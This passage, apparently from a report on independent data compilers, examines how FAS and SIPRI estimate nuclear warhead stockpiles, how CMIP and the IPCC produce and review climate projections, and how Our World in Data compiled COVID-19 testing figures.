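Estimates of the American stockpile drew partly on hints from officials. In February 2013 Donald Cook, who ran defense programs at the National Nuclear Security Administration, told a conference that the stockpile had shrunk by about 87% since 1967. The 1967 total, 31,255, was already public, so an 87% cut implied that 4,063 warheads remained. Kristensen writes in *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced* that this did not fit the estimate of 4,650, so he asked Cook to confirm the percentage. Cook replied that the correct figure was approximately 85%, which implies about 4,688 warheads.

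This exchange can count for or against the method. The estimate was good enough to catch an official's mistake before the government had released the number. But Cook's reply also showed the researchers that they were nearly right, and the next year Kristensen acknowledged in *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified* that the estimate relied partly on that reply. The 2009 estimate also had some help, because the Bush administration had announced that it would cut the 2001 stockpile "nearly in half", and later that it would cut another 15%. Those percentages were useful only to someone who already had a good idea of the total.

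A bigger limitation is that the checks cover only the United States. Britain and France have occasionally given approximate numbers, but Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have never disclosed the size of their arsenals. An error of 1% or 2% for the United States, with its detailed budgets and open hearings, is little guide to the error for Pakistan. The Notebook expresses the most confidence in its figures for the United States, Britain and France, less in those for Russia, and the least in the rest.

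The closest thing to a check on Kristensen and Korda's estimate of Russia's warheads came in March 2026, when Admiral Richard Correll told Congress that Russia had about 4,600, including 2,600 for its long-range forces. Correll heads US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. The US government had not given a total for Russia in more than three decades. Kristensen and Korda's estimate of about 4,400 is 4% lower than Correll's figure.

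However, they had seen Correll's figure first. Their estimate of 2,606 long-range warheads was consistent with it, but their old estimate of shorter-range weapons was too low to fit his total, so they raised that estimate. They kept their total below 4,600 because Correll had said "approximately" and had given the shorter-range weapons as "up to 2,000". The remaining gap of 200 is therefore weak evidence of how accurate either figure is. Correll's figure was itself an American intelligence estimate, and Russia has confirmed neither number.

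FAS did better on the trend in Russia's arsenal. In 2020 Strategic Command predicted a large increase in Russia's shorter-range weapons, but the Notebook kept reporting no evidence of one. In March 2026 the State Department told the Senate that there were still no signs of a large-scale increase.

Kristensen and Korda's caution about official forecasts looks less justified in China's case. In 2021 they stressed that many earlier American projections of Chinese forces had proved exaggerated, and said it remained to be seen whether China would at least double its stockpile within a decade, as officials had forecast. They now estimate that China has about 620 warheads, up from roughly 250 in 2015, and expect the number to grow.

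### Advocates whose numbers others use

Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded FAS, partly so that the public could discuss nuclear weapons. It argues that governments should disclose the size of their stockpiles, and it has repeatedly asked the United States to do so, often without success. It also wants smaller arsenals. In its overview of world forces, FAS writes that nuclear-armed states' plans to keep large arsenals indefinitely conflict with the aims of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When the 2013 US figure came out, Kristensen complained that President Obama had cut only 309 warheads in four years.

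People with different views use the numbers anyway. Kristensen reports in *Nuclear Research Highlighted by Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Senator John Kerry cited the Notebook's estimate of Russia's shorter-range weapons when the Senate was considering New START in December 2010. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Indians and Pakistanis each use the Notebook as the benchmark for the other's arsenal, and Russian journalists and analysts use it for their own country's forces. FAS also quotes NATO officials who called its data "the best for open source information that doesn't come from any one nation".

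Most of this testimony comes from FAS or its supporters. For example, the Ploughshares Fund, which had funded Cochran's work for more than twenty years, celebrated the 2010 result in *Disclosure of Nuclear Numbers Reveals Accuracy of NGO Experts*. Kerry's use of the estimate is stronger evidence, because a senator in a treaty debate had to expect opponents to attack a bad number.

One reason for the trust is probably that officials who know the classified number can't discuss it in public but can cite the Notebook. Another is that FAS campaigns for the release of figures that could prove its estimates wrong, which an organization that slanted its estimates would have reason to avoid.

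The table's estimates of the American stockpile were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with no consistent bias. But a critic worried about bias would look harder at the estimates for America's rivals, because low ones weaken the case for building more American weapons. The Notebook's estimates for those countries have tended to be lower than the more alarming claims. In 2011, for instance, news reports about tunnels in China led to claims that it had 1,800 to 3,000 warheads, when the Notebook's estimate was in the hundreds.

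General Robert Kehler, then commander of US Strategic Command, also put the Chinese arsenal at several hundred. This is some reassurance, because he had no obvious motive to play down a rival's forces, and Kristensen and colleagues warn that the American military, the main source of public information on Russian warheads, tends to favor worst-case estimates.

### One team behind both SIPRI and FAS

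The FAS total matches the SIPRI yearbook's exactly because the same people produce both. Kristensen and Korda write SIPRI's chapter on nuclear forces, and its tables summarize their work in the Nuclear Notebook and on the FAS website, according to a footnote in the chapter. Norris and the NRDC team contributed to the chapter from 1985 until 2000, and Kristensen has been a co-author since 2001.

The count also appears in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which Norwegian People's Aid publishes with FAS to track support for banning nuclear weapons. All three publications depend on one small team, so a journalist who finds the same number in each might mistakenly think that three organizations had confirmed it.

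Official estimates provide a partly independent check on the Notebook. In 2011 the New York Times reported that American assessments put Pakistan's arsenal at anywhere from the mid-90s to more than 110 warheads, which largely matched the Notebook's estimate. But the Notebook also draws on intelligence statements, and Kristensen and colleagues warn of an "echo chamber" in which governments and outside researchers keep citing each other, sometimes without the reader knowing.

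### The count in 2026

At the start of 2026, the nine nuclear-armed states had an estimated 12,187 warheads. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available to the armed forces, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The last column of the table follows the Notebook's ranking of how reliable its estimates are.

| Country | Military stockpile | Total inventory | Authors' confidence |
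|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Medium |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Higher |
| China | 620 | 620 | Lower |
| France | 290 | 370 | Higher |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Higher |
| India | 190 | 190 | Lower |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Lower |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Lower |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Lower |

The total of 12,187 looks far more precise than it is. It includes the Notebook's estimate of 1,794 shorter-range Russian warheads, and the American government's estimate for those alone spans a range of 1,000 warheads. "About 12,000" would be fairer. The exact figure is useful mainly because readers can trace it back to the estimates for each country.

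Year-to-year changes are even harder to interpret. The estimate for military stockpiles rose by about 130 warheads between January 2025 and January 2026. China accounted for about 20 of these. Russia's figure also rose, which Kristensen and colleagues attribute largely to their revision after Correll's testimony, so part of the apparent growth is warheads that Russia probably already had. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reported the ninth yearly increase in a row. The upward trend may well be real, since several countries are building more warheads, but the size of the latest rise is unreliable.

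The total inventory is still falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, but the stockpile of warheads available for use is rising. A politician could truthfully cite either number, so it matters which one people mean.

### Governments are releasing less

The estimates depend on governments releasing some information, and governments are releasing less of it. The United States disclosed its stockpile regularly until 2018. The Trump administration stopped the practice in 2019, and the Biden administration revived it in 2021. A year later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*, Secretary of State Antony Blinken gave only a vague percentage for how much the stockpile had shrunk since 1967. The government rejected another FAS request in February 2024, then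 released the figures that July. The FAS overview for 2026 lists no official figure since.

Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing figures for its operational stockpile, deployed warheads and deployed missiles. It also raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads, so outsiders will find it hard to tell when the arsenal grows. France said in early 2026 that it would also stop disclosing its figures. The Federation's greater confidence in its British and French numbers therefore rests on information that will become older each year.

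For Russia, the researchers' main loss is the data from New START. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia has also blocked access from abroad to some of the websites the researchers used. They can still watch bases from above, but they no longer have a declared total to work backward from, and they expect to become less confident in their estimates over time.

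Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the estimates are still accurate. FAS has the best public track record of any outside group that counts warheads, but it earned that record when the US government released the true numbers. Without such releases, the estimates could grow less accurate for years and nobody outside government would be able to tell.

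## Climate modeling groups and the IPCC

Anyone can compare a forecast of global warming with later temperatures, whereas an estimate of Russia's warheads can go unchecked for decades. Most warming forecasts come from several dozen modeling groups at weather services, government laboratories and universities. The groups work much like estimators, except that nobody is hiding the answer from them. They run the same experiments and pool the results through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which acts as a compiler. The IPCC then assesses the published research for governments, and it is the body people usually have in mind when they propose a scientific panel for AI.

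### From a modeling group to a government

In August 2021, governments approved an IPCC estimate that, under an intermediate emissions scenario, the world would be about 2.7°C warmer in 2081–2100 than in 1850–1900.

The number started with researchers who model economies and energy systems. They wrote a set of emissions scenarios, which are possible futures for population, technology and policy, each with yearly emissions. In the middle scenario, carbon dioxide emissions stay near current levels until about 2050 and then fall. Each modeling group fed the same data into its own climate model, a program that divides the atmosphere and oceans into blocks and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Many processes, such as cloud formation, are too small for the blocks, so each group approximates them in its own way. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which runs the project,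 gives these differences as the reason for comparing models on its *CMIP Overview* web page.

The groups uploaded their results in a standard format to an online archive. Researchers elsewhere analyzed them and published papers, and IPCC authors weighed those papers against other evidence. The authors are unpaid volunteers who assess existing research. Outside experts commented on a first draft, and experts and governments commented on a second. The full report on physical science drew about 78,000 comments, and the authors had to respond to them. The IPCC names every expert reviewer in the published report.

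The last step was the Summary for Policymakers, a few dozen pages drawn from a report of more than 2,000. Government delegates approve each summary line by line and by consensus, with the scientists in the room. They accept the full report without negotiating its text. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said in an AFP interview on SpaceDaily that scientists and governments have to agree "down to the last word and comma". They failed to approve a summary only once, in 1995, and carried it over to the next session.

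Delegates can object to a sentence, but the authors can refuse any change that the chapters don't support. A delegate who wanted 2.5°C in place of 2.7°C would have had little chance. Delegates can more easily get material left out. In 2014, governments removed figures on emissions by country income group from the mitigation summary, though the material stayed in the underlying report. After governments approve the summary, the authors edit the chapters to match it, which makes some critics suspect that politicians rewrite the science. The IPCC's rules allow these edits only for consistency and minor corrections.

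Line-by-line approval is slow, but it commits governments to the result, because a delegation that later disputed the text would be disputing something its own government had let through. Geden (2025) describes the outcome as an official view of climate change that countries usually don't question in UN climate negotiations. In March 2023, the IPCC's members, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, adopted a summary that begins by stating that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming" (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023*, 2023).

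### Identical experiments and an open archive

CMIP grew out of a 1990 project that compared models of the atmosphere alone. Every group simulated the years 1979 to 1988 with the same observed sea temperatures, and by 1995, 31 groups had taken part, nearly the whole field. Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, trace how CMIP then extended the comparison to "coupled" models, which also simulate the ocean.

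If two groups choose their own assumptions about carbon dioxide, nobody can tell whether their results differ because of the assumptions or the models. So in one of CMIP's first experiments, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year in every model, doubling in about 70 years. If one model has warmed by 1.5°C by then and another by 2.5°C, nearly all of the difference must come from the models.

At first, only a few groups could see the results. In the mid-2000s, the third phase, CMIP3, opened all of its data to any student or researcher. Its archive held a little over 30 terabytes. More than 50 modeling centers took part in the sixth phase, CMIP6, and its archive exceeds 14 petabytes, more than 400 times the size of CMIP3's.

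The open archive lets critics who distrust the IPCC's interpretation of the models download the output and reanalyze it. It also separates the people who build the models from those who use the results. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues complain that many users treat the models as black boxes, so these users' papers do little to help improve the models.

### The IPCC's timetable and the research

The IPCC and CMIP became closely linked because the IPCC needed model results on time. For its 2001 assessment, the IPCC produced 40 emissions scenarios but approved them only a year before publication, and most groups managed to run just two. CMIP3 therefore included scenarios from the start, and its organizers scheduled it to provide results in time for the 2007 assessment. Four of the seven figures in one of that assessment's summaries came from CMIP. The organizers later skipped the name CMIP4 so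 that their phase numbers would match the IPCC's assessment numbers.

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues report that these deadlines put researchers under heavy pressure during CMIP5, which used so much computing and staff time that it blocked other work at the modeling centers. Policymakers want scenario runs, but scientists learn little from them about how the climate works, because so many assumptions change at once. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues also think CMIP has drawn the field toward the largest and most complex models. Ecologists and economists, by comparison, use models of varying complexity.

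The organizers accepted part of this criticism. In *Contributions to Climate Science of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, Carlson and Eyring (2016) explained that groups in CMIP6 could run most experiments when they were ready, as long as they also completed a small common set. Scenarios became optional. The organizers endorsed 21 sets of further experiments, each needing commitments from at least ten modeling centers. That gave the centers some control over how they spent their time.

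CMIP7 is still tied to the IPCC, though. Its "Assessment Fast Track" is a smaller group of experiments meant to be ready for the next IPCC report. WCRP expected the first CMIP7 data in mid-2026.

### How past projections turned out

Modelers often test a model by having it reproduce past temperatures. A close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may have adjusted the model with those temperatures in mind. A better test is to compare an old projection with the temperatures that followed.

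Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, did this for 17 projections of global average temperature. The oldest dated from 1970 and the newest from the IPCC's 2001 report. The researchers compared each projection with observed warming from its publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 met this test, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

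A projection can fail because the model is wrong or because its authors guessed wrongly about future emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared how much the temperature rose for a given amount of forcing, which is the extra energy, in watts per square meter, that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate. They divided the change in temperature by the change in human-caused forcing, then multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

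implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing increase of 1.8 watts, and the world then warmed by 0.6°C from an increase of 1.2 watts. The projection was 50% too high. But the formula gives 1.85°C per doubling in both cases, so the error came from the assumed emissions, not the model's physics.

On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. One projection from 1970 failed, although it had passed the simple test. Several models of that period were probably too sensitive because they ignored the time oceans take to warm. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which largely cancelled out the first error.

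The score is good, but the 17 projections came from fewer than 17 models. Three came from a 1988 study led by James Hansen of NASA, which ran one model with three scenarios. Gavin Schmidt, who wrote the test with three colleagues, works at the same NASA institute. His involvement doesn't seem to have made the test lenient, since all three of the 1988 projections failed the simple comparison and one also failed the corrected version.

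The test also covers only global average temperature, which is easier to project than rainfall in a particular country, and most of the models in it are obsolete. Their record is a reason to trust the basic physics and the people who apply it, but a new model can still be wrong.

### The hot models

Some new models got the amount of warming wrong. A model's response is usually measured by its climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows if carbon dioxide doubles and stays there. In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues examined 27 of the CMIP6 models and found sensitivities from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. Ten were above 4.5°C, mainly because of how they simulated clouds. The IPCC's 2021 report put the likely range at 2.5°C to 4°C, based on temperature records, ancient climates and the physics of clouds and other processes.

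For the first time, the IPCC adjusted its temperature projections with other evidence instead of using a plain average, which would have weighted every model equally. One approach gave more weight to models that matched the warming of recent decades. The other used a much simpler model set to the IPCC's own range for climate sensitivity. The IPCC averaged the results of the two approaches to get its published figures, including the 2.7°C. Under high emissions, the plain average of the models would have been several tenths of a degree higher.

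This adjustment made the numbers more accurate, as far as anyone can tell, but harder to reproduce. Someone who downloads the CMIP6 data and takes an average will not get the IPCC's figure. Hausfather, Schmidt, Zelinka and two colleagues warned in *Nature* in 2022 that many researchers were still averaging all the models and so overstating future warming. Anyone could use the archive, but the judgment about which models to trust was in an IPCC chapter that many of the archive's users had evidently not applied.

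The models are also not independent of one another. Groups borrow code, so two models may agree only because they share it. Australia's main CMIP6 model, for instance, uses an atmosphere model from the British weather service, and both the Australian and British models projected too much warming. But models that share code can still produce different results. Norway's model shares much of its code with an American one, but its climate sensitivity is about 2.5°C, while the American model's is above 5°C. Critics are right that 50 models are not 50 independent estimates, which is a good reason to check the projections against temperature records and ancient climates, as the IPCC did.

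### The stolen emails and the glacier error

In November 2009, a few weeks before a climate summit in Copenhagen, somebody stole more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England and put them online. The unit compiled one of the main records of global temperature, and several of its staff had written for the IPCC. In the emails, researchers discussed how to resist requests for their data. The unit's director asked colleagues to delete messages about an IPCC report, and in a 1999 email he described using a "trick" to "hide the decline".

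The decline was in tree-ring data, some of which stop tracking thermometer readings after about 1960. The director had joined thermometer data to the tree-ring series in a graph for the cover of a 1999 report, without saying so. Sir Muir Russell, a retired civil servant who led one of several inquiries, judged that graph misleading. His team also criticized the unit and the university for a lack of openness, but did not doubt the scientists' honesty. The team then tested the temperature record itself, using station data from public sources and a program it wrote in under two days, and got much the same result as the unit.

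Critics called the inquiries too friendly. A second inquiry, under Lord Oxburgh, produced only a few pages, and Oxburgh had interests in renewable energy. A more persuasive check came from Richard Muller, a skeptical physicist who had criticized existing temperature records. He assembled a new record called Berkeley Earth, partly funded by a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2011 his team reported warming very close to that in the older records. Hausfather and colleagues included both Berkeley Earth and the East Anglia record among the five temperature records in their test.

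The second scandal was an error by the IPCC itself. A chapter on Asia in its 2007 assessment said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued, which is physically implausible for so much ice. The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine interview. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the error remained. When an Indian government paper disputed that the glaciers were in such danger, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010.

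The error was in one paragraph of a report of nearly a thousand pages, and the Summary for Policymakers did not repeat it. It still damaged the IPCC more than its size would suggest, because the IPCC's main claim to authority was the quality of its review. Reviewers had flagged the problem in their comments, but the authors failed to act on them.

The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In its August 2010 report, the council called the assessment process successful overall but found the management out of date for so large a task. It recommended that review editors make sure authors respond to serious comments, and that authors flag sources that had not been peer-reviewed. It also criticized the 2007 summary on climate impacts for expressing high confidence in vague statements with little evidence.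 The IPCC adopted many of the proposals over the next two years, including a conflict-of-interest policy, an executive committee and a procedure for correcting errors.

### The dispute over high-emission scenarios

Critics have a stronger case about the scenarios. From 2011, climate researchers heavily used one called RCP8.5, in which forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square meter by 2100. Coal use would have to grow about fivefold to reach that level. Many papers still called the scenario "business as usual", so their damage estimates looked like forecasts of what would happen without new policies.

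Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and longtime critic of how the IPCC handles scenarios, argues in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that modelers included the successor to RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, in CMIP6 because it suited their research, whether or not it was plausible. Researchers then used what CMIP offered, and the IPCC assessed what they had published. Pielke thinks this could happen without any misconduct. The objection is serious because every step after the first could follow the rules and still pass on the bias.

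Modelers had legitimate reasons to want a high-emission scenario such as RCP8.5. High emissions make the climate's response easier to distinguish from natural variation, so modelers need fewer runs. They can also use a high-emission run to study a world that is 2°C or 3°C warmer, whatever year that warming arrives. For this reason, the IPCC organized many of the findings in its 2021 report by level of warming. It also considered the likelihood of the highest scenarios low, but by then researchers had been using RCP8.5 for a decade, and the report still featured its successor prominently.

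The argument resumed in April 2026, when the committee that designs scenarios for CMIP published a new set for CMIP7 without the old extremes. Public, a newsletter hostile to the IPCC, argued that regulators, insurers and coastal planners had spent years treating the top scenario as the likely future. Some of its examples are weak. It lists Britain's Climate Change Act, which dates from 2008, three years before RCP8.5. President Trump claimed the IPCC had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", according to *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, by the liberal watchdog group Media Matters. But the committee belongs to CMIP, and the IPCC does not comment on individual papers before it assesses them. The conservative *National Review*'s editors welcomed the revision as a blow to alarmism but conceded that one could read the committee's reasons as a justification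 of current climate policy.

A projection from RCP8.5 gave the warming that would follow if emissions rose as much as the scenario assumed, without predicting that they would. The 1988 projections show that a model can be roughly right about how much warming follows from given emissions even when its emissions scenario is wrong. This distinction is clear to modelers, but someone planning a seawall, who just wants to know how high the sea will rise, could easily miss it.

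### Whether the summaries exaggerate

Critics also suspect that the IPCC's findings become more alarming as they reach the public. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) tested this by having language models score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims. The study compared each assessment's Technical Summary, which scientists write, with its Summary for Policymakers, and then compared the Summary for Policymakers with coverage in ten large American and British news outlets. It did not compare either summary with the chapters.

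At both stages, the claims shifted toward the severe end of the evidence but stayed within the ranges the IPCC accepts. For example, if the Technical Summary gave a range for sea-level rise, the later text tended to stress the upper part. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets showed similar patterns. Dropping expressions of uncertainty contributed less to the shift, and picking the worst scenario contributed almost nothing.

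The shift is consistent but fairly small. By Pielke's account, the language models scored each pair from −2 to +2, and the average shift between the two summaries was 4% to 13% of the maximum, depending on the assessment. A 13% shift is about a quarter of a point, which is what would result if a net 26 or so in every 100 claims became one point more severe. The press added another 5% to 9%.

The study can't refute the older complaint that climate scientists understate the danger, though Pielke thinks it does. It takes the Technical Summary as its baseline, and if that document is too cautious, a summary could lean toward the severe end of it and still be too mild. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) counted the IPCC's formal expressions of uncertainty in its 2013 report on physical science and found the tone "remarkably conservative", with medium confidence on average. Others blame the governments,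 including Fielder Cook (2023), who argued that their approval process led to a summary that played down the risks.

There may also be a good reason for some of the shift. Somebody deciding whether to build a flood barrier has more use for the upper end of a range than the lower. Stressing the upper end makes the summary more relevant to that decision, but somewhat less credible to people who suspect the IPCC of alarmism.

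The IPCC has even less control over what happens after publication. Its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming found that emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 to keep warming to that level with little or no overshoot. *Communications* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, recounts how campaigners turned this into a warning that the world had 12 years left to prevent dangerous climate change.

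### Trust among governments and among voters

Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton scientist and longtime IPCC author, told E&E News that the IPCC had been "singularly successful" in winning the trust of all governments, which could then negotiate based on its science (*The IPCC said humans cause climate change*). He has a stake in saying so, but governments approved IPCC reports by consensus for decades, which supports his claim, at least up to 2025.

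American voters' trust in climate scientists has differed by party and ideology, even though they were judging the same scientists and published evidence. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of liberal Democrats had a lot of trust in climate scientists to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change, compared with 15% of conservative Republicans.

The email affair probably widened the gap. Surveys by Yale and George Mason universities found that the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in January 2010. The recession and other factors may have contributed to the fall, but Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, who ran the surveys, found that the loss of trust in scientists was mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualist views. The inquiries that cleared the scientists, and the later success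 of their projections, may have mattered a great deal to other researchers, but they did not prevent the partisan divide that Pew measured six years later.

### American withdrawal and the stalled seventh assessment

On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the United States out of the IPCC and dozens of other bodies, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, so in practice a country leaves by no longer taking part. The American government had already stopped taking part in early 2025, when it missed a plenary session for the first time since 1988 and NASA ended its contract to support the working group on mitigation.

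The IPCC's trust fund depends entirely on voluntary contributions. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal, the United States had supplied about 30% of the IPCC's funding to date, or $67 million, and gave nothing in 2025. Sweden's core grant makes up a similar share of SIPRI's income. American scientists are still involved, because universities and other organizations nominated them and philanthropies pay for their travel. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at American institutions in the seventh assessment.

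The larger threat to that assessment is a dispute among the remaining members. Governments will review their progress under the Paris climate agreement in 2028, and many want all three main reports by then. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later. Supporters of a later date argue that authors need a reasonable pace and that scientific work should not be fitted to a political deadline. Modelers made a similar complaint about the IPCC's own timetable. Opponents suspect that the aim is delay itself. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa quotes a Pacific island envoy who called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries were holding up the reports.

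The Addis Ababa meeting was the sixth to end without a timeline. For the first assessment, governments took seven months to agree on one. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that the four options still under consideration all schedule the physical science report for April or May 2028, but differ on when the other two reports would follow.

The same quarrel nearly stopped the IPCC's work. Because members decide by consensus, it also kept them from agreeing on a budget in October, and without a budget the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that members approved a 2027 budget at an online meeting in December but put off the timeline until they meet in Singapore in March. Skea had said that they would need to decide on the timeline before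 the end of 2026 to publish all three reports by the end of 2028, so publication by then now looks very unlikely. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, said work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

More than 30 African countries warned that poor internet and unreliable electricity would keep them out of an online meeting. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten managed to take part, according to its *Q&A* (2026) on the budget deal.

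## Our World in Data: publishing other bodies' numbers

Our World in Data is a free website that publishes more than 14,000 interactive charts on over 120 topics, from child mortality to armed conflict. It has no member governments that could delay its work, as the IPCC's have done. According to its *About* page, most of the data comes from other organizations, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN and the World Bank. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, its staff collected figures on tests and vaccinations themselves, because nobody else was doing it for the whole world.

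### From a book plan to a charity

The economist Max Roser began collecting data in 2011 for a book about global problems. In Our World in Data's history (2019), he writes that he grew up thinking poverty, hunger and war were all getting worse, and was angry to learn that many problems had become less severe. In 2012 he moved to Oxford to work with Tony Atkinson, a leading researcher on inequality. Atkinson was unhappy about a typo in a table in one of his books, which helped persuade them both to put the research online, where they could correct mistakes. Roser built the first version of the site on nights and weekends, and worked as a bicycle tour guide to pay for it.

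The site opened to the public in May 2014. That December the Nuffield Foundation, which had rejected an earlier application, gave it £75,883. A year later most of the money was gone and both research assistants had left. A reader started a crowdfunding campaign, and 139 people gave $26,086 in two weeks, which kept the project going until the Gates Foundation made a one-year grant in August 2016.

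In 2018 the team founded a nonprofit, Global Change Data Lab, which owns the site and its software. Researchers at the University of Oxford contribute the scientific content. The charity's legal purposes, listed in the Charity Commission's *Global Change Data Lab* entry, require it to be impartial and observe "strict political neutrality". The rules and histories described above include no such clause for SIPRI or the Federation of American Scientists.

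The charity's income in 2025 was £4.55 million, according to Global Change Data Lab's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026). The Gates Foundation provided 32% of it, a somewhat larger share than Sweden's core grant to SIPRI. Because the charity also spent Gates money left over from earlier years, the foundation paid for 48% of the year's spending. Donations from 886 people came to £277,729, or 6% of income. Nearly half the income came from other grants and donations that the charity could spend as it liked. Our World in Data's *How we're funded* (2024) lists the Wellcome Trust and Coefficient Giving among its funders. The trustees warn that losing any one major funder could significantly affect the charity's ability to operate.

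### What a compiler does to the data

Before a figure reaches a chart, someone has to choose a source, match country names, and often divide by population or join several series. In Hear This Idea's *Edouard Mathieu on Our World in Data* (2022), Mathieu, who runs the site's data work, says people rarely think about this stage between raw counts and research models.

Our World in Data's chart *Global GDP over the long run* shows how much judgment this can take. It covers the year 1 to 2025 by joining one source for the years before 1820, another for 1820 to 1989, and World Bank data for the rest. The site names all three sources and states that it applied "major processing" to the data. SIPRI faces the same problem when it extends its spending data back in time, since a careless join can show growth that never happened.

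Some inconsistencies come from the source data. Our World in Data's *Incomes across the distribution* explains that the World Bank's data on living standards measures income after taxes and benefits in rich countries, but consumption in most poorer ones. If two people each earn $10 a day and spend $8, the one in the rich country would count as living on $10 and the other on $8. A compiler can warn readers about this but can't fix it without a new survey.

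Readers can trace most figures to their source and download the data, but they have somewhat less freedom with the software. In March 2026, Our World in Data (2026) offered its code under a standard open-source license that let anyone reuse it. By November, according to its *Latest* page, people could still read the code but needed permission to reuse it. Critics can therefore still check how the site processes its data.

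### Counting COVID-19 tests

Eight people worked on Our World in Data at the start of 2020, and they normally updated their charts once a year. In late February they turned almost entirely to COVID-19. Mathieu, Dattani and Rodés-Guirao recall in *How our team at Our World in Data became a global data source* that the WHO's daily figures often contained obvious errors. World totals did not match the sum of the country figures, and a country's cumulative deaths could be lower than the day before. Roser and his colleague Hannah Ritchie copied the numbers by hand in the early mornings.

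For cases and deaths, the team soon switched to data from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and later from Johns Hopkins University. But a country's count of confirmed cases meant little without the number of tests it had done. If two countries each report 1,000 cases, one from 5,000 tests and the other from 100,000, 20% of tests were positive in the first and 1% in the second. The first country is probably missing far more infections. No international body was collecting testing figures, so the team began collecting them in March.

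Some countries reported the number of people tested for COVID-19 and others reported the number of tests or samples, so a person who took three tests might count once in one country and three times in another. In *A cross-country database of COVID-19 testing*, Hasell, Mathieu and colleagues (2020) labeled each series by its unit, or as "units unclear" when they could not tell. They did not try to convert everything to one unit, which would have required guessing how often people took repeat tests.

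They did set rules for what to include:

- The figures had to cover PCR tests, the laboratory tests that countries generally used to confirm cases. Some countries mixed these with antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection.
- A total had to include both positive and negative results, and cover the whole country.
- Testing capacity did not count, and neither did tests that a government had sent out but nobody had yet used.
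- Tests still awaiting a result were left out where the source listed them separately.

By the end of August 2020 the database covered 94 countries with 69% of the world's population. It eventually covered more than 130 countries and territories.

Corrections were harder to handle. Many governments published only a running total, and when they found a mistake, they changed the total without saying which days it affected. On August 8, 2020, for example, Poland removed 236,927 samples from its count. Subtracting one day's total from the next could then give a negative number of tests. The team kept these changes as published, warned users in the notes, and added a seven-day average to smooth out smaller revisions. When a country didn't report daily, they filled the gaps for up to 21 days by assuming the total rose evenly, so an increase of 7,000 over a week became 1,000 tests a day.

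Some figures came from volunteers who had already gathered their own country's data. Each day the team picked three of these at random and compared them with the official source. If one was wrong, they replaced the volunteers' data for the entire series. Readers also reported errors. More than 700 people eventually contributed to the project's public repository on GitHub by finding sources, translating or suggesting fixes.

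These checks show whether the database copied the official figures correctly, but they would not catch a ministry's miscount of its tests. Even accurate test counts are limited evidence of how well a country detects cases. Hasell and colleagues cite a modeling study that used their data and found only a weak correlation between tests per confirmed case and the share of cases detected.

### Counting vaccinations

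When vaccination began in Britain in December 2020, Mathieu wanted to track it worldwide. The team had asked international health institutions whether they planned to do so, and none were planning to. Roser was reluctant at first because everyone was tired and he assumed somebody else would do it. Mathieu persuaded him by suggesting that a weekly update would be enough.

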